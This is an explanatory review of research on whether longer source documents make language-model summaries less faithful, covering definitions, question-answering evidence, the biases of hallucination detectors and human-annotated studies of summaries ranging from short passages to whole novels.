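# Input length and hallucination in language-model summaries: the evidence and the proposed causes

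## The claim and the terms needed to test it

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise documents such as court filings and scientific papers. The summaries sometimes contain things that the document does not say. Researchers call this hallucination, and people often say it becomes more common as the document gets longer. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of machine-written summaries that experts checked by hand, mentions "the expectation that longer passages lead to more hallucinations" but reports that some models did worse on the shorter passages. Half of its passages had between 106 and 380 words, so this finding provides little evidence about long documents. In the wider literature, some studies find more errors with longer inputs, some find no change, and some find fewer.

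### Terms

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In the process, it also learns grammar and acquires a lot of knowledge about the world (its prior knowledge). When it writes, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how strongly that token influences the next one. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can accept at once. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives context windows of about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 and 128,000 to a million for some recent models. Input length is the number of tokens the model reads, including instructions, and output length is the number it writes.

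"Hallucination" has two meanings, as Bao and colleagues point out. It can mean that a text is false, or that it departs from the source, the document or documents the model has to work from. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is true and is still a hallucination in the second sense. Research on summaries mostly uses the second sense. Suppose the source is this:

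> The council voted on Monday to build a new bridge. It will cost £4 million and open in 2028. Two councillors opposed it because the road crosses a nature reserve.

And suppose a model returns this summary:

> The council voted to build a £4 million bridge, which will open in 2027. Shop owners welcomed the decision.

The date is a contradiction because it conflicts with the source. The happy shop owners are invented content because nothing in the source confirms or refutes them. Researchers call these "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations, respectively, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. The summary also leaves out the two opponents. This omission may mislead a reader badly, but it is not a hallucination. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that the source supports. If this summary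 makes four statements (a vote, a price, a date and a welcome), the source supports two of them, so its faithfulness is 50%.

Studies define hallucination and its types differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Ji and colleagues call an addition extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source, whether or not it is true. Bao and colleagues use that label only for unverifiable additions that are also not factual, and call acceptable ones, such as a president's first name, "benign". *HALoGEN* (2025), a test of hallucination across several tasks, counts every unsupported statement in a summary as hallucinated even if it is correct.

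### Two questions in one

A researcher can give a model the first ten pages of a 100-page annual report, then all 100 pages, and compare the two summaries. The document stays the same, but the model reads more of it. The researcher can instead compare a summary of the whole report with a summary of another company's ten-page report. These two documents differ in length and probably in most other respects as well.

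The two tests need not give the same answer. The extra ninety pages contain useful evidence. For example, a model that has read only the opening may guess at the year's profit, and the accounts at the back would correct the guess. But the extra pages also contain more figures that the model could confuse with one another. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) includes a test of the first kind, which cuts off scientific papers and government reports at successive maximum lengths. In such tests, the pages the model never saw may support a statement that the pages it read do not, so the result depends on which text the checker uses.

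Comparisons of the second kind are common because anyone with a collection of news articles and a collection of scientific papers can run one. But the two collections differ in more than length, which confounds the comparison.

### What changes along with length

*An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) compares five standard collections of short documents, mostly news, with five of long ones: scientific papers from two repositories, patents, legislative bills and government reports. The long documents have on average 8.3 times as many tokens, and their reference summaries, the examples supplied with each collection, are 6.9 times as long. A system that imitates these longer summaries writes more text, so it has many more chances to make errors, whatever the length of its input.

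Compression is also higher in the long collections, where each summary token had to cover 1.4 times as much source text. This matters because a sentence that condenses more text can copy less of it, and *FEQA* (2020), a question-based method for checking summaries, reports more factual errors in sentences that copy less. The subject matter changes too, from general news to specialised texts full of formulas and terminology.

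Newer collections control some of these differences better, but not all. *LongNovel* (2026) takes all its sources from novels, at lengths of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens, so the genre doesn't change from news to science as the sources get longer. But the summaries also get longer, from 900 words for the shortest sources to 1,500 for the longest, and the compression ratio nearly quadruples.

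Many experiments also lengthen the input by adding documents, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of the number of documents. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, tested the number of documents separately. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia passages, two to four of which held the necessary facts. They removed irrelevant passages step by step and extended the remaining ones with text from the same Wikipedia pages, keeping the token count the same and the useful facts in roughly the same place. Most of the models scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, though Qwen2 hardly changed. When the irrelevant passages came from random pages instead of related ones, the larger models did better with more of them. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from having to tell similar documents apart.

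The last item on the list is the position effect, a change in how well a model uses material depending on where it appears in the input. News articles put their main points early. Koh and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 60% of the important sentences are in the first 30% of the article. In long documents the important content is more evenly spread, so a model that neglects the middle misses more of it.

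### Errors per statement and errors per summary

If each statement in a summary independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a summary of *n* statements contains at least one such error is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18% for ten statements and 45% for thirty. A study of a single model could therefore correctly report that hallucination more than doubled if it measured the share of summaries with an error, or that it didn't change if it measured the share of statements that are unsupported.

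The share of summaries containing an error can even rise while the error rate per statement falls. If the rate per statement fell from 2% to 1% while the summary grew from ten statements to thirty, the share of summaries with an error would rise from 18% to 26%. Summary lengths in real collections differ by more than this. In the survey by Koh and colleagues, the reference summaries for one collection of BBC news are a single sentence long, and those for government reports average 21 sentences. At an error rate of 2% per sentence, that difference alone would raise the share of faulty summaries from 2% to about 35%.

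The best count depends on the purpose. A lawyer may care whether a summary contains any false sentence at all, because a single one makes the document unusable. Testing whether longer input makes a model less reliable requires either the rate of hallucination per statement or summaries of equal length.

Real errors are not independent. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a snowball effect, in which one wrong token leads to further errors. If errors cluster like this while the average stays at 2%, fewer than 45% of the thirty-statement summaries will contain an error, but those that do will tend to contain several. The rate may also vary within a summary. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that hallucinations are concentrated towards the end of long outputs, so output length may affect the rate per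 statement as well as the number of statements.

### Where the claim came from

Researchers worried about unfaithful summaries before today's chatbots existed. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) presented a method for reducing "fake summaries". *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that Tobias Falke and colleagues found hallucinated content in a quarter of machine-written summaries in 2019. The best-known early figures come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). Trained annotators read 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by four systems. Depending on the system, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained a hallucination that all three annotators had marked. Most of the hallucinated content was invented.

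The articles in that collection are short, averaging 438 tokens, and the training data was a likelier cause of the hallucinations than length. The systems learned from introductory sentences written by journalists, and 77% of those introductions contained unsupported material. Maynez and colleagues inferred, but did not test, that the problem must also exist for longer summaries, since connections over longer distances make the task harder.

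The result that tied the problem to input length came three years later, from an experiment on answering questions. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a known answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. They gave the models 10, 20 or 30 passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain it. Then they moved the useful passage around. An answer counted as correct if any of the accepted answers appeared anywhere in the output. The version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the longer context window scored as follows:

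| Passages | Average input (tokens) | Answer in first passage | Answer in the middle | Answer in last passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,476 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 2,946 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 4,419 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

The model scored 56.0% with no passages, from prior knowledge alone, and 88.6% with only the useful passage. So it could score lower with the useful passage in the middle of 20 or 30 than with no passages. The table also shows that the effect of input length depended on the answer's position. Tripling the input lowered the score by 3.5 points when the answer came first and by about ten when it was in the middle, but did not lower it when the answer came last.

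Papers on summarisation soon cited the experiment as evidence about hallucination. In *Improving Faithfulness of Large Language Models in Summarization*, Li, Li and Zhang (2024) propose summarising a document through overlapping windows. They write that Liu and colleagues saw performance fall as inputs grew, and that hallucination is therefore "particularly serious in long document summarization". The idea still appears in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which lists diluted attention and information overload among the triggers of hallucination when sources are long.

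The results from Liu and colleagues are weaker evidence about hallucination in summaries than they appear, because the study measured neither summaries nor invented content. Its scoring rule gives zero to a refusal, a name copied from the wrong passage and a name the model made up. Only the last is invented content, while the copied name is a misreading of the input. The rule also misses some invented content, since an output with the right name and three fabricated details gets full marks.

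Later work shows that such failures can take several forms. Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on questions with retrieved passages, at input lengths from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, and categorised the failures of several of them. As inputs grew, Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on copyright grounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro triggered its own safety filters, Mixtral produced repeated or random text, and DBRX summarised the passages instead of answering. All of these failures would lower accuracy, but most involve no made-up fact. Several of the stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became more accurate as the input grew.

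Length alone can reduce performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% on mathematics, question answering and coding tasks as inputs grew, even where the models could retrieve everything they needed. But these figures again measure only whether tasks were done correctly, so they don't show what the models wrote when they failed.

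In a summary, the closest equivalent of a lost passage, one the model fails to use, is an omission. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* found that models summarising long inputs drew on the beginning or the end and largely ignored the middle. *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation* (2025) describes the same pattern in summaries of several scientific papers as under-use of the source. A model that overlooks a passage may leave its subject out, which makes the summary less complete but no less faithful. It may instead write about the subject and fill the gap from prior knowledge. Lost evidence leads to hallucination only in the second case, and an accuracy score does not measure how often that happens.

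## How unsupported statements are detected in summaries of long documents

Checking a summary by hand means reading the source, which can take hours if it is long. Many studies therefore use a detector, a program that judges whether the source supports each statement. Detectors make mistakes, and if they make more on longer sources, a study can report a rise in hallucination that didn't happen.

### The usual procedure

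The first step is to split the summary into sentences or atomic facts, which are statements too small to split further. The sentence "The council voted to build a £4 million bridge", from the example above, contains two atomic facts, that the council voted to build the bridge and that its price is £4 million.

The second step selects passages of the source to compare with each statement. Some detectors use every passage, while others search for the most relevant ones. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, search for the source sentences closest in meaning to the summary sentence and add a few neighbouring sentences on each side.

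In the third step, a model scores each pair of passage and statement. It may be an entailment model, trained to determine whether one text follows from another, or a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether the passage supports the statement.

The last step takes the highest score for each statement and averages these scores over the summary. If M(dᵢ, sⱼ) is the score for passage dᵢ and statement sⱼ, and the summary has m statements, then:

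faithfulness = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ M(dᵢ, sⱼ)

With invented scores, the bridge summary might come out like this:

| Statement | Source sentence 1 | Source sentence 2 | Source sentence 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to build a bridge | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| The bridge will cost £4 million | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| It will open in 2027 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
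| Shop owners welcomed the decision | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The average is 0.50, which matches the faithfulness a careful reader would find. The procedure uses the highest score because a statement needs support from only one place, so it doesn't matter that two of the three source sentences leave out the price.

A detector with a large enough context window can skip the second step. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses MiniCheck, an entailment model, to label each summary sentence as supported or unsupported by the whole source. The summary's faithfulness score is the share of sentences labeled as supported.

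### When the source is too long for the detector

Many older entailment models build on BERT, an early language model that accepts at most 512 tokens. Its attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples that part of the computation. The book chapters in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) average 5,101 tokens, so a BERT-type detector needs about ten pieces to cover a typical one. Cutting the chapter off at the limit would be worse, because correct statements about the other nine-tenths would look invented.

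Splitting works well if a single passage contains all the evidence for a statement. But suppose an annual report gives each quarter's profit in a different chapter, and its summary includes the statement that profits fell all year. The statement is correct, but no single passage supports it, so even its highest score is low and the detector wrongly flags it as unsupported. Longer documents probably cause more of these false alarms, since their summaries combine material from more places.

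A split can also separate a sentence from the one that explains it. The second sentence of the bridge source begins with "It", so a detector given only that sentence can't determine what will cost £4 million. Mujahid and colleagues measured the effect of including neighbouring sentences, using summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. For the same summaries, the detector AlignScore gave an average score of 0.36 when given single source sentences, 0.52 with one neighbour on each side and 0.64 with two.

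The same study includes science-fiction stories with summaries by experts. Even with two neighbours on each side, AlignScore gave these summaries an average of 0.24 and MiniCheck 0.19, while a third detector, UniEval, gave them 0.70. It is unlikely that four-fifths of what the experts wrote was unsupported. Mujahid and colleagues also found that in the legal texts and the stories, most detectors gave lower scores to broad claims, which resemble many parts of the source. The pattern reversed for collections of research papers, perhaps because several papers make the same point. The study had no human labels for these summaries, so some of the low scores may be correct.

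Splitting the source into passages can also hide errors. Suppose each irrelevant passage has a 1% chance of seeming to support a false statement, independently of the others. The false statement then goes undetected 10% of the time if the source has ten passages, and 63% of the time if it has a hundred. A search that always returns the same number of passages limits this problem.

Taking the highest score also ignores contradictions elsewhere in the source. A planning document may give 2027 as the opening date on page 3 and correct it to 2028 on page 90. A summary that says 2027 gets a high score from page 3, and page 90 has no effect. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes a method that finds the passage that most strongly supports each claim and the one that most strongly contradicts it, then subtracts the second score from the first.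 The method also splits the document at five scales, into up to 31 overlapping chunks, so that the evidence is more likely to stand out in at least one.

### How often detectors agree with people

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared detectors with human judgments on eight collections of summaries. The sources included news, meetings, government reports, scientific papers and short stories, and their average length ranged from about 770 to 7,600 words, depending on the collection. The study reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful cases that the detector accepts and the share of unfaithful cases that it flags, so guessing gives 50%.

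| What the detector compares with each summary | MiniCheck | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source at once | – | 64.1% |
| Each document or section, highest score | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Chunks of fixed length, highest score | 62.3% | – |
| Each document or section, average score | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Each document or section, lowest score | 56.5% | 57.8% |

The lowest-scoring method does badly because it requires every document to support the statement. The top results are close together, and all are nearer to chance than to a perfect score. Length was not the main source of difficulty. Given the whole source, GPT-4o scored 52.2% on news stories, the collection with the shortest sources, and 80.1% on medical papers more than four times as long.

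A judge that reads the whole source at once is subject to the position effect. Wan and colleagues rearranged the documents so that those most similar to the summary came first, in the middle or last. The order should not affect whether the source supports the summary, but changing it shifted GPT-4o's balanced accuracy by up to 7.8 points. The largest shift came from a collection of 90 summaries, where seven changed verdicts could produce it. The average shift across the five collections tested was between 3 and 4 points. Wan and colleagues recommend scoring each document separately and taking the highest score, which makes the order irrelevant with little loss of accuracy.

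Detectors also make many errors on short sources. Bao and colleagues found that the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 62.31% on FaithBench's summaries of short passages, and most were near 50%. They had picked summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so these figures understate accuracy on ordinary summaries. For nine of the 13 detectors, over 70% of the errors were clear hallucinations that the detector accepted.

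Human-annotated examples can make a language-model judge much better at detecting hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge other summaries of the same article, with human annotators' notes on what is wrong with each. Every FaithBench article has ten annotated summaries, so the judge was given nine and assessed the tenth. The examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy as a judge from 68.8% to 84.0%. With them, it missed 74 of 396 summaries with clear hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. However, people must first annotate several summaries of every article, which is expensive if the article is a 100-page report.

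Because human labels for long sources are scarce, some researchers create the errors themselves. Liu, Halder and colleagues took expert summaries of book chapters and had GPT-4o alter about half of them, either by adding a made-up sentence or by rewriting a sentence to contradict the original. They then trained a BERT-type detector that splits the source and summary into chunks and learns to combine information from all of them before classifying the summary. Its balanced accuracy was 67.2%, against 57.4% for GPT-4o-mini as a judge and 54.0% for RefChecker, a method that has GPT-4o-mini check one claim at a time. However, they also report that the detector caught 73.2% of the altered summaries and that 54.5% of its flags were correct. Those two figures imply a balanced accuracy below 60%, so the size of its lead is uncertain. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) uses the same approach for documents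 of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, with errors injected into half of the responses.

Artificial errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a detector on several benchmarks in turn and measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct. The detector scored 0.996 on a benchmark of deliberately produced errors, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two benchmarks of errors that models had made unprompted.

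One of those two is their own benchmark, TRIVIA+. It has 3,224 answers by three language models to questions about supplied texts, some as long as 94,000 characters, with human labels for every sentence. These are answers and not summaries, but the detector's task is similar. Chen and colleagues conclude that all detectors get much worse on long texts:

| | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
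|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing a hallucination | 40.0% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| F1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| F1, fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

The first row weakens this conclusion. When hallucinations are rarer, the same false-alarm rate produces more wrong flags for every correct one, which lowers F1 even if the detector is just as good. Over the whole benchmark, the Claude judge caught 82% of the hallucinated answers, and its other scores imply that it flagged about 29% of the rest. If both rates were the same at every length, its F1 would still fall from about 0.73 for the short texts to 0.64 for the long ones. This is as large as the drop that Chen and colleagues observed, so there is no sign that the judge got worse. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell by more than twice as much, so it probably did. (The first row is not good evidence that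 longer texts reduce hallucination either, because the researchers selected questions where one model's answer had little overlap with the reference answer.)

Other results are also mixed. In *LongNovel*, detectors tended to do worse as the novel extracts grew towards 100,000 tokens, partly because some open models produced repetitive text or wrote a new summary instead of checking the one they had. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of questions about long financial documents, found no relation between the length of the text and the share of verified hallucinations that its detector missed. When *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) replaced full research papers with only the relevant passage, one detector's F1 rose by 0.118 and another's fell by 0.026.

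### How a detector can create a false length effect

A detector's measured error rate depends on three numbers: the true share of unsupported statements (e), the share of these that it catches (s), and its false-alarm rate, the share of supported statements that it wrongly flags (f). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relationship in terms of correct answers. For errors it is:

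measured rate = s × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose 5% of the statements in summaries are unsupported and a detector catches 80% of them, regardless of source length. The detector also wrongly flags 5% of supported statements when the source is short and 15% when it is long, perhaps because the evidence is more spread out.

| | Short sources | Long sources |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80% × 5% = 4% | 80% × 5% = 4% |
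| False alarms | 5% × 95% = 4.75% | 15% × 95% = 14.25% |
| Measured error rate | 8.75% | 18.25% |

The measured rate of unsupported statements more than doubles even though the summaries are equally faithful. Because 95% of the statements are supported, a ten-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds 9.5 points to the measured rate, while a ten-point drop in the share of errors caught removes only half a point.

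These numbers are invented, but a false-alarm rate of 15% is realistic. FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of the clean summaries in FaithBench, which are short but difficult. At that level of accuracy, a true hallucination rate of 5% would be measured as almost 17%.

The bias can also hide a real length effect. Suppose the true error rate doubled from 5% to 10% as inputs got longer, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%. If the share of errors caught fell from 80% to 42.5%, the measured rate would stay at exactly 8.75%.

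### Designs that avoid the problem

Researchers can correct for the detector's errors if they know its error rates at each length. People check one sample of statements from summaries of short sources and another from summaries of long ones, which gives s and f for each group. Solving the formula for the true rate gives:

e = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the long sources in the example, the corrected rate is (18.25 − 15) / (80 − 15), or 5%. The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges.

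Using only the sample from short sources would leave most of the bias, since the corrected rate would be (18.25 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 17.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses a similar mistake in comparisons between models. If a judge is more accurate on one model's output than on another's, correcting both with the same estimates can create a difference between them. The bias can be severe when s and f are close.

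The correction needs many human labels. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, estimating the true rate for the long sources in the example to within two percentage points would take about 2,600 statements that people had checked and found to be supported, even if the detector scored an unlimited number of summaries.

It takes less work to keep the detector's task the same at every length. For example, a model can summarise a short report alone, then again with unrelated documents placed around it. The detector compares both summaries with the short report alone, so only the summariser's input grows. The instructions must specify which document to summarise, or correct statements about the other documents will count as hallucinations. The two summaries should also be about equally long. In experiments that cut a document off at successive lengths, the detector can compare every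 summary with the full document. This also keeps its reading task the same, although a lucky guess about the missing pages will count as supported. In the length experiment by Wan and colleagues, the detector's task changes, because MiniCheck compares each summary with a set of documents that grows with the input.

Researchers can also avoid relying on a detector by planting facts in the documents, because they then know the right answers in advance. Human readers can replace the detector too, but they also make mistakes. TRIVIA+ used 18 annotators and collected between two and six judgments for each answer. After two rounds of training, the annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. Chen and colleagues suspect that the length of the texts made the work hard.

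## What human readers found when source length varied

The clearest test with human readers used BART and PEGASUS, two language models from 2020 that researchers often trained to write summaries. The original models accept only about 1,000 tokens. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, built versions that read the first 1,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens of a document. Three people then checked the summaries sentence by sentence, and faithfulness did not fall as the limit rose.

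### Reading more of the same document

Koh and colleagues got past the usual limit on input length by giving the models a form of attention that needs less computation because it compares each token only with its neighbours. They trained a separate version for each limit, on scientific papers averaging 6,446 tokens and on US government reports averaging 9,409. They then picked 17 documents at random from each collection and gathered the 12 summaries that the versions had written of each document, for a total of 204 summaries per collection.

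The annotators were a finance professional and two doctoral students, one in public health and one in computer science. They read 4,190 sentences and labelled each as consistent with the source or as one of seven kinds of error. A summary's score was the share of consistent sentences, averaged over the three annotators. The design's strengths are that the annotators checked summaries of the same documents at every limit, which kept their task the same, and that no summary could exceed 512 tokens.

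The table shows how many percentage points faithfulness changed for each extra 1,000 tokens in the limit:

| | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| BART, opening of the document | +1.98 | +1.03 |
| PEGASUS, opening of the document | +0.81 | +0.67 |
| BART, selected sentences | −0.29 | +0.03 |
| PEGASUS, selected sentences | −0.14 | +0.12 |

Only the first figure, which amounts to about 14 points between the lowest limit and the highest, is statistically significant (p < 0.05). This is weak evidence that reading more helps, because even with no real effect, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. But all four figures for opening text are positive, so there is no sign that reading more did harm.

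The likely reason is that the models with low limits missed most of what they had to summarise. For a sample of 700 papers and 100 reports, annotators traced each sentence of the reference summary to the source paragraph that contained the idea. A limit of 1,000 tokens cut off about 80% of this material, 4,000 cut off 40%, and 8,000 cut off 20%. The second thousand tokens held more of it than the first. The summaries also covered more of the main ideas as the limit rose, significantly so in three of the four cases.

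Training probably made the problem worse. The reference summaries covered the whole document, so a version given only the opening had to learn to write about pages missing from its input. The BBC introductions that Maynez and colleagues studied had a similar effect. A chatbot not trained on cut-off documents may just summarise the ten pages it gets, in which case adding the other ninety would improve faithfulness less.

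These results show what happens when a model reads more of the same document, but not whether summaries of long documents are less faithful than summaries of short ones. Errors appeared in 81% of the summaries of reports and 35% of the summaries of papers. The reports are about one and a half times as long, but they were also close to their original form, while the papers had gone through a clean-up that made them easier to summarise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Koh and colleagues think the clean-up explains why the models made fewer mistakes about names, references and circumstances in the papers.

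### Feeding the models selected sentences

Half of the versions received selected sentences instead of the document's opening. A program picked sentences from the whole document that shared the most word pairs with the reference summary, until it reached the length limit. A real system could not do this, because it would need the reference summary in advance. The experiment shows how well a system could do if it selected sentences perfectly by this standard.

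Summaries of selected sentences generally covered more of the main ideas, but they were often less faithful than summaries of the opening. In particular, the models more often connected statements wrongly. A sentence can lose its meaning when it is separated from its neighbours. For example, if a paper reports on page 3 that one method failed, and on page 9 that "this raised accuracy by ten points", where "this" is a different method, a model that sees the two sentences side by side may credit the gain to the method that failed. In at least one exception to the pattern, PEGASUS with 1,000 tokens of selected sentences had the lowest share of faulty summaries of any version on government reports, though that share was still 60%.

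In the lower half of the table, the selected sentences included important material at every limit, and faithfulness hardly changed as the input grew from 1,000 tokens to 8,000. This fits the explanation that longer openings helped because they contained evidence that shorter ones lacked, and it suggests that length itself did little harm in this range. However, a larger selection leaves fewer gaps between sentences, so it is probably easier to follow, which could have hidden some harm from length.

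### Short passages of different lengths

FaithBench, the collection by Bao and colleagues, covers 75 passages, so it allows a comparison of different documents. Its annotators called a clear hallucination "benign" if a reader would find it acceptable and "unwanted" otherwise. Some models did worse on the shorter passages. For most models, the share of unwanted hallucinations fell as the passages got longer, while the shares of benign and debatable ones followed no consistent pattern. If these are shares of all the hallucinations marked, as in the paper's comparison of models, the unwanted share could fall even if errors became more common.

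Bao and colleagues looked at a random sample of hallucinations from short passages and found that the models often added information, some of it hard to verify even with outside sources. One source in the collection is a single sentence from February 2020 that gives the number of confirmed cases in China and elsewhere without mentioning a disease. A model's summary added that they were cases of "the disease". A model has little to condense in a text this short, so it may be more likely to add information.

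FaithBench has very few passages of more than 400 words, and it includes a passage only if hallucination detectors disagreed about its summaries. If this filter affected short and long passages differently, it could have created the trend or hidden a real one.

Some passages were also traps, such as a two-sentence passage whose first sentence is about a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and whose second is about a James Taylor album with the same name. GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album. If the traps tend to be short, as this one is, they would raise the error rate for short passages for reasons unrelated to length.

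### Summaries of whole books

Books are hundreds of times longer than these passages, so their summaries are much harder to check. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) avoided this difficulty by having annotators read only the summaries. GPT-4 summarised 100 recently published books, averaging 190,000 tokens, in chunks of about 4,000 tokens. It summarised each book twice, once by merging summaries of the chunks and once by updating a running summary. Four annotators marked 1,193 places they found confusing, and other annotators agreed with 79.7% of the marks.

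The merged summaries had about 13 errors per 100 sentences, and the running ones had 22. Most were gaps, such as a "mysterious man" whom the summary never identifies. Internal contradictions occurred about once per 100 sentences with either method. In one, a character marries his brother to a woman who is apparently their mother. Chang and colleagues make clear that these figures measure coherence, not faithfulness. A reader who hasn't read the book can't tell that a smoothly written subplot is invented or that an important character is missing.

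Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, did measure faithfulness. They hired 14 people who had already read one or more recent books for pleasure, and bought copies of 26 of those books, which ranged from about 50,000 to 244,000 tokens. Using new books made it less likely that the models had seen them in training. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers rated each claim and, where they could, quoted evidence from a searchable copy of the book. The results, as percentages of claims, were:

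| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partly supported | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 11.3 | 13.1 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 4.6 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

Claude 3 Opus read the longest stretches of text and was the most faithful. GPT-4-Turbo read chunks almost fifty times as long as GPT-4's, and nearly the same share of its claims were faithful, though more were plainly unfaithful. A model could therefore read a hundred thousand tokens at once and still be fairly faithful. But the table can't show how length affects any one model, because the models differ in much more than chunk size and those with small chunks also had to merge many partial summaries.

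Few summaries were free of errors, even from models with a high rate of faithful claims. The readers rated every claim faithful in only four of the 130 summaries, and none of those four was by Claude 3 Opus. Its summaries had about 23 claims each, so if each claim independently had a 9% chance of being unfaithful, about one summary in nine should be free of errors, or two or three of the 24 it completed.

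Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims. The largest group, 38.6%, misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 31.5% were about events. For example, one summary describes a mother confronting the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, which never happens in the book. Only 36.8% of the errors contradicted something the book states directly. Refuting half of them required indirect reasoning, which helps explain why the automatic judges in the study missed many of them.

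Some of the most striking inventions came from text outside the story. The books still contained their acknowledgements and author biographies, and the last chunk was sometimes only a short fragment of these. For every model except Claude 3 Opus, such material affected between 19% and 35% of summaries. Some summaries only described whom the author thanked, but others confused characters with people named in this material or made up a plot. One reader complained that a summary dwelt on "themes of digital age" although the story isn't set in the modern world; the book's last pages listed the author's social media accounts. In these cases the model had too little story to work with, as in the short passages in FaithBench, so very short inputs can also lead to hallucination.

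With long inputs, some summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book. This happened in at least 20% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and in 7.7% of those by GPT-4-Turbo, two models that often received the whole book as input. This position effect concerns what a summary covers, not whether it is true. Readers also complained of omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and in 65% to 85% of those by the other models.

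A more recent study, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), relies less on human readers. Deng, Lee and colleagues gave eight models whole novels of up to 114,000 tokens and asked for summaries that answered questions about particular passages. GPT-4o then checked each summary against the passage of about 4,000 tokens that the question came from. Its judgments agreed with those of three experts more than 90% of the time. The models had more trouble with fine details than with broad themes, and their results depended on where in the book the passage was. This method gives the judge less to read, but it may penalise a correct statement whose evidence is in another chapter. The study compares positions within the 16 novels, which average 101,000 tokens, rather than shorter and longer inputs.

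### How far to trust the labels

Human readers often disagree. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a modest 0.52 for the sentence labels that Koh and colleagues collected. In Kim and colleagues' study of novels, a second reader checked 115 claims from two of the books and agreed on 91.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. In FaithBench, agreement could be as low as zero before the annotators discussed their differences.

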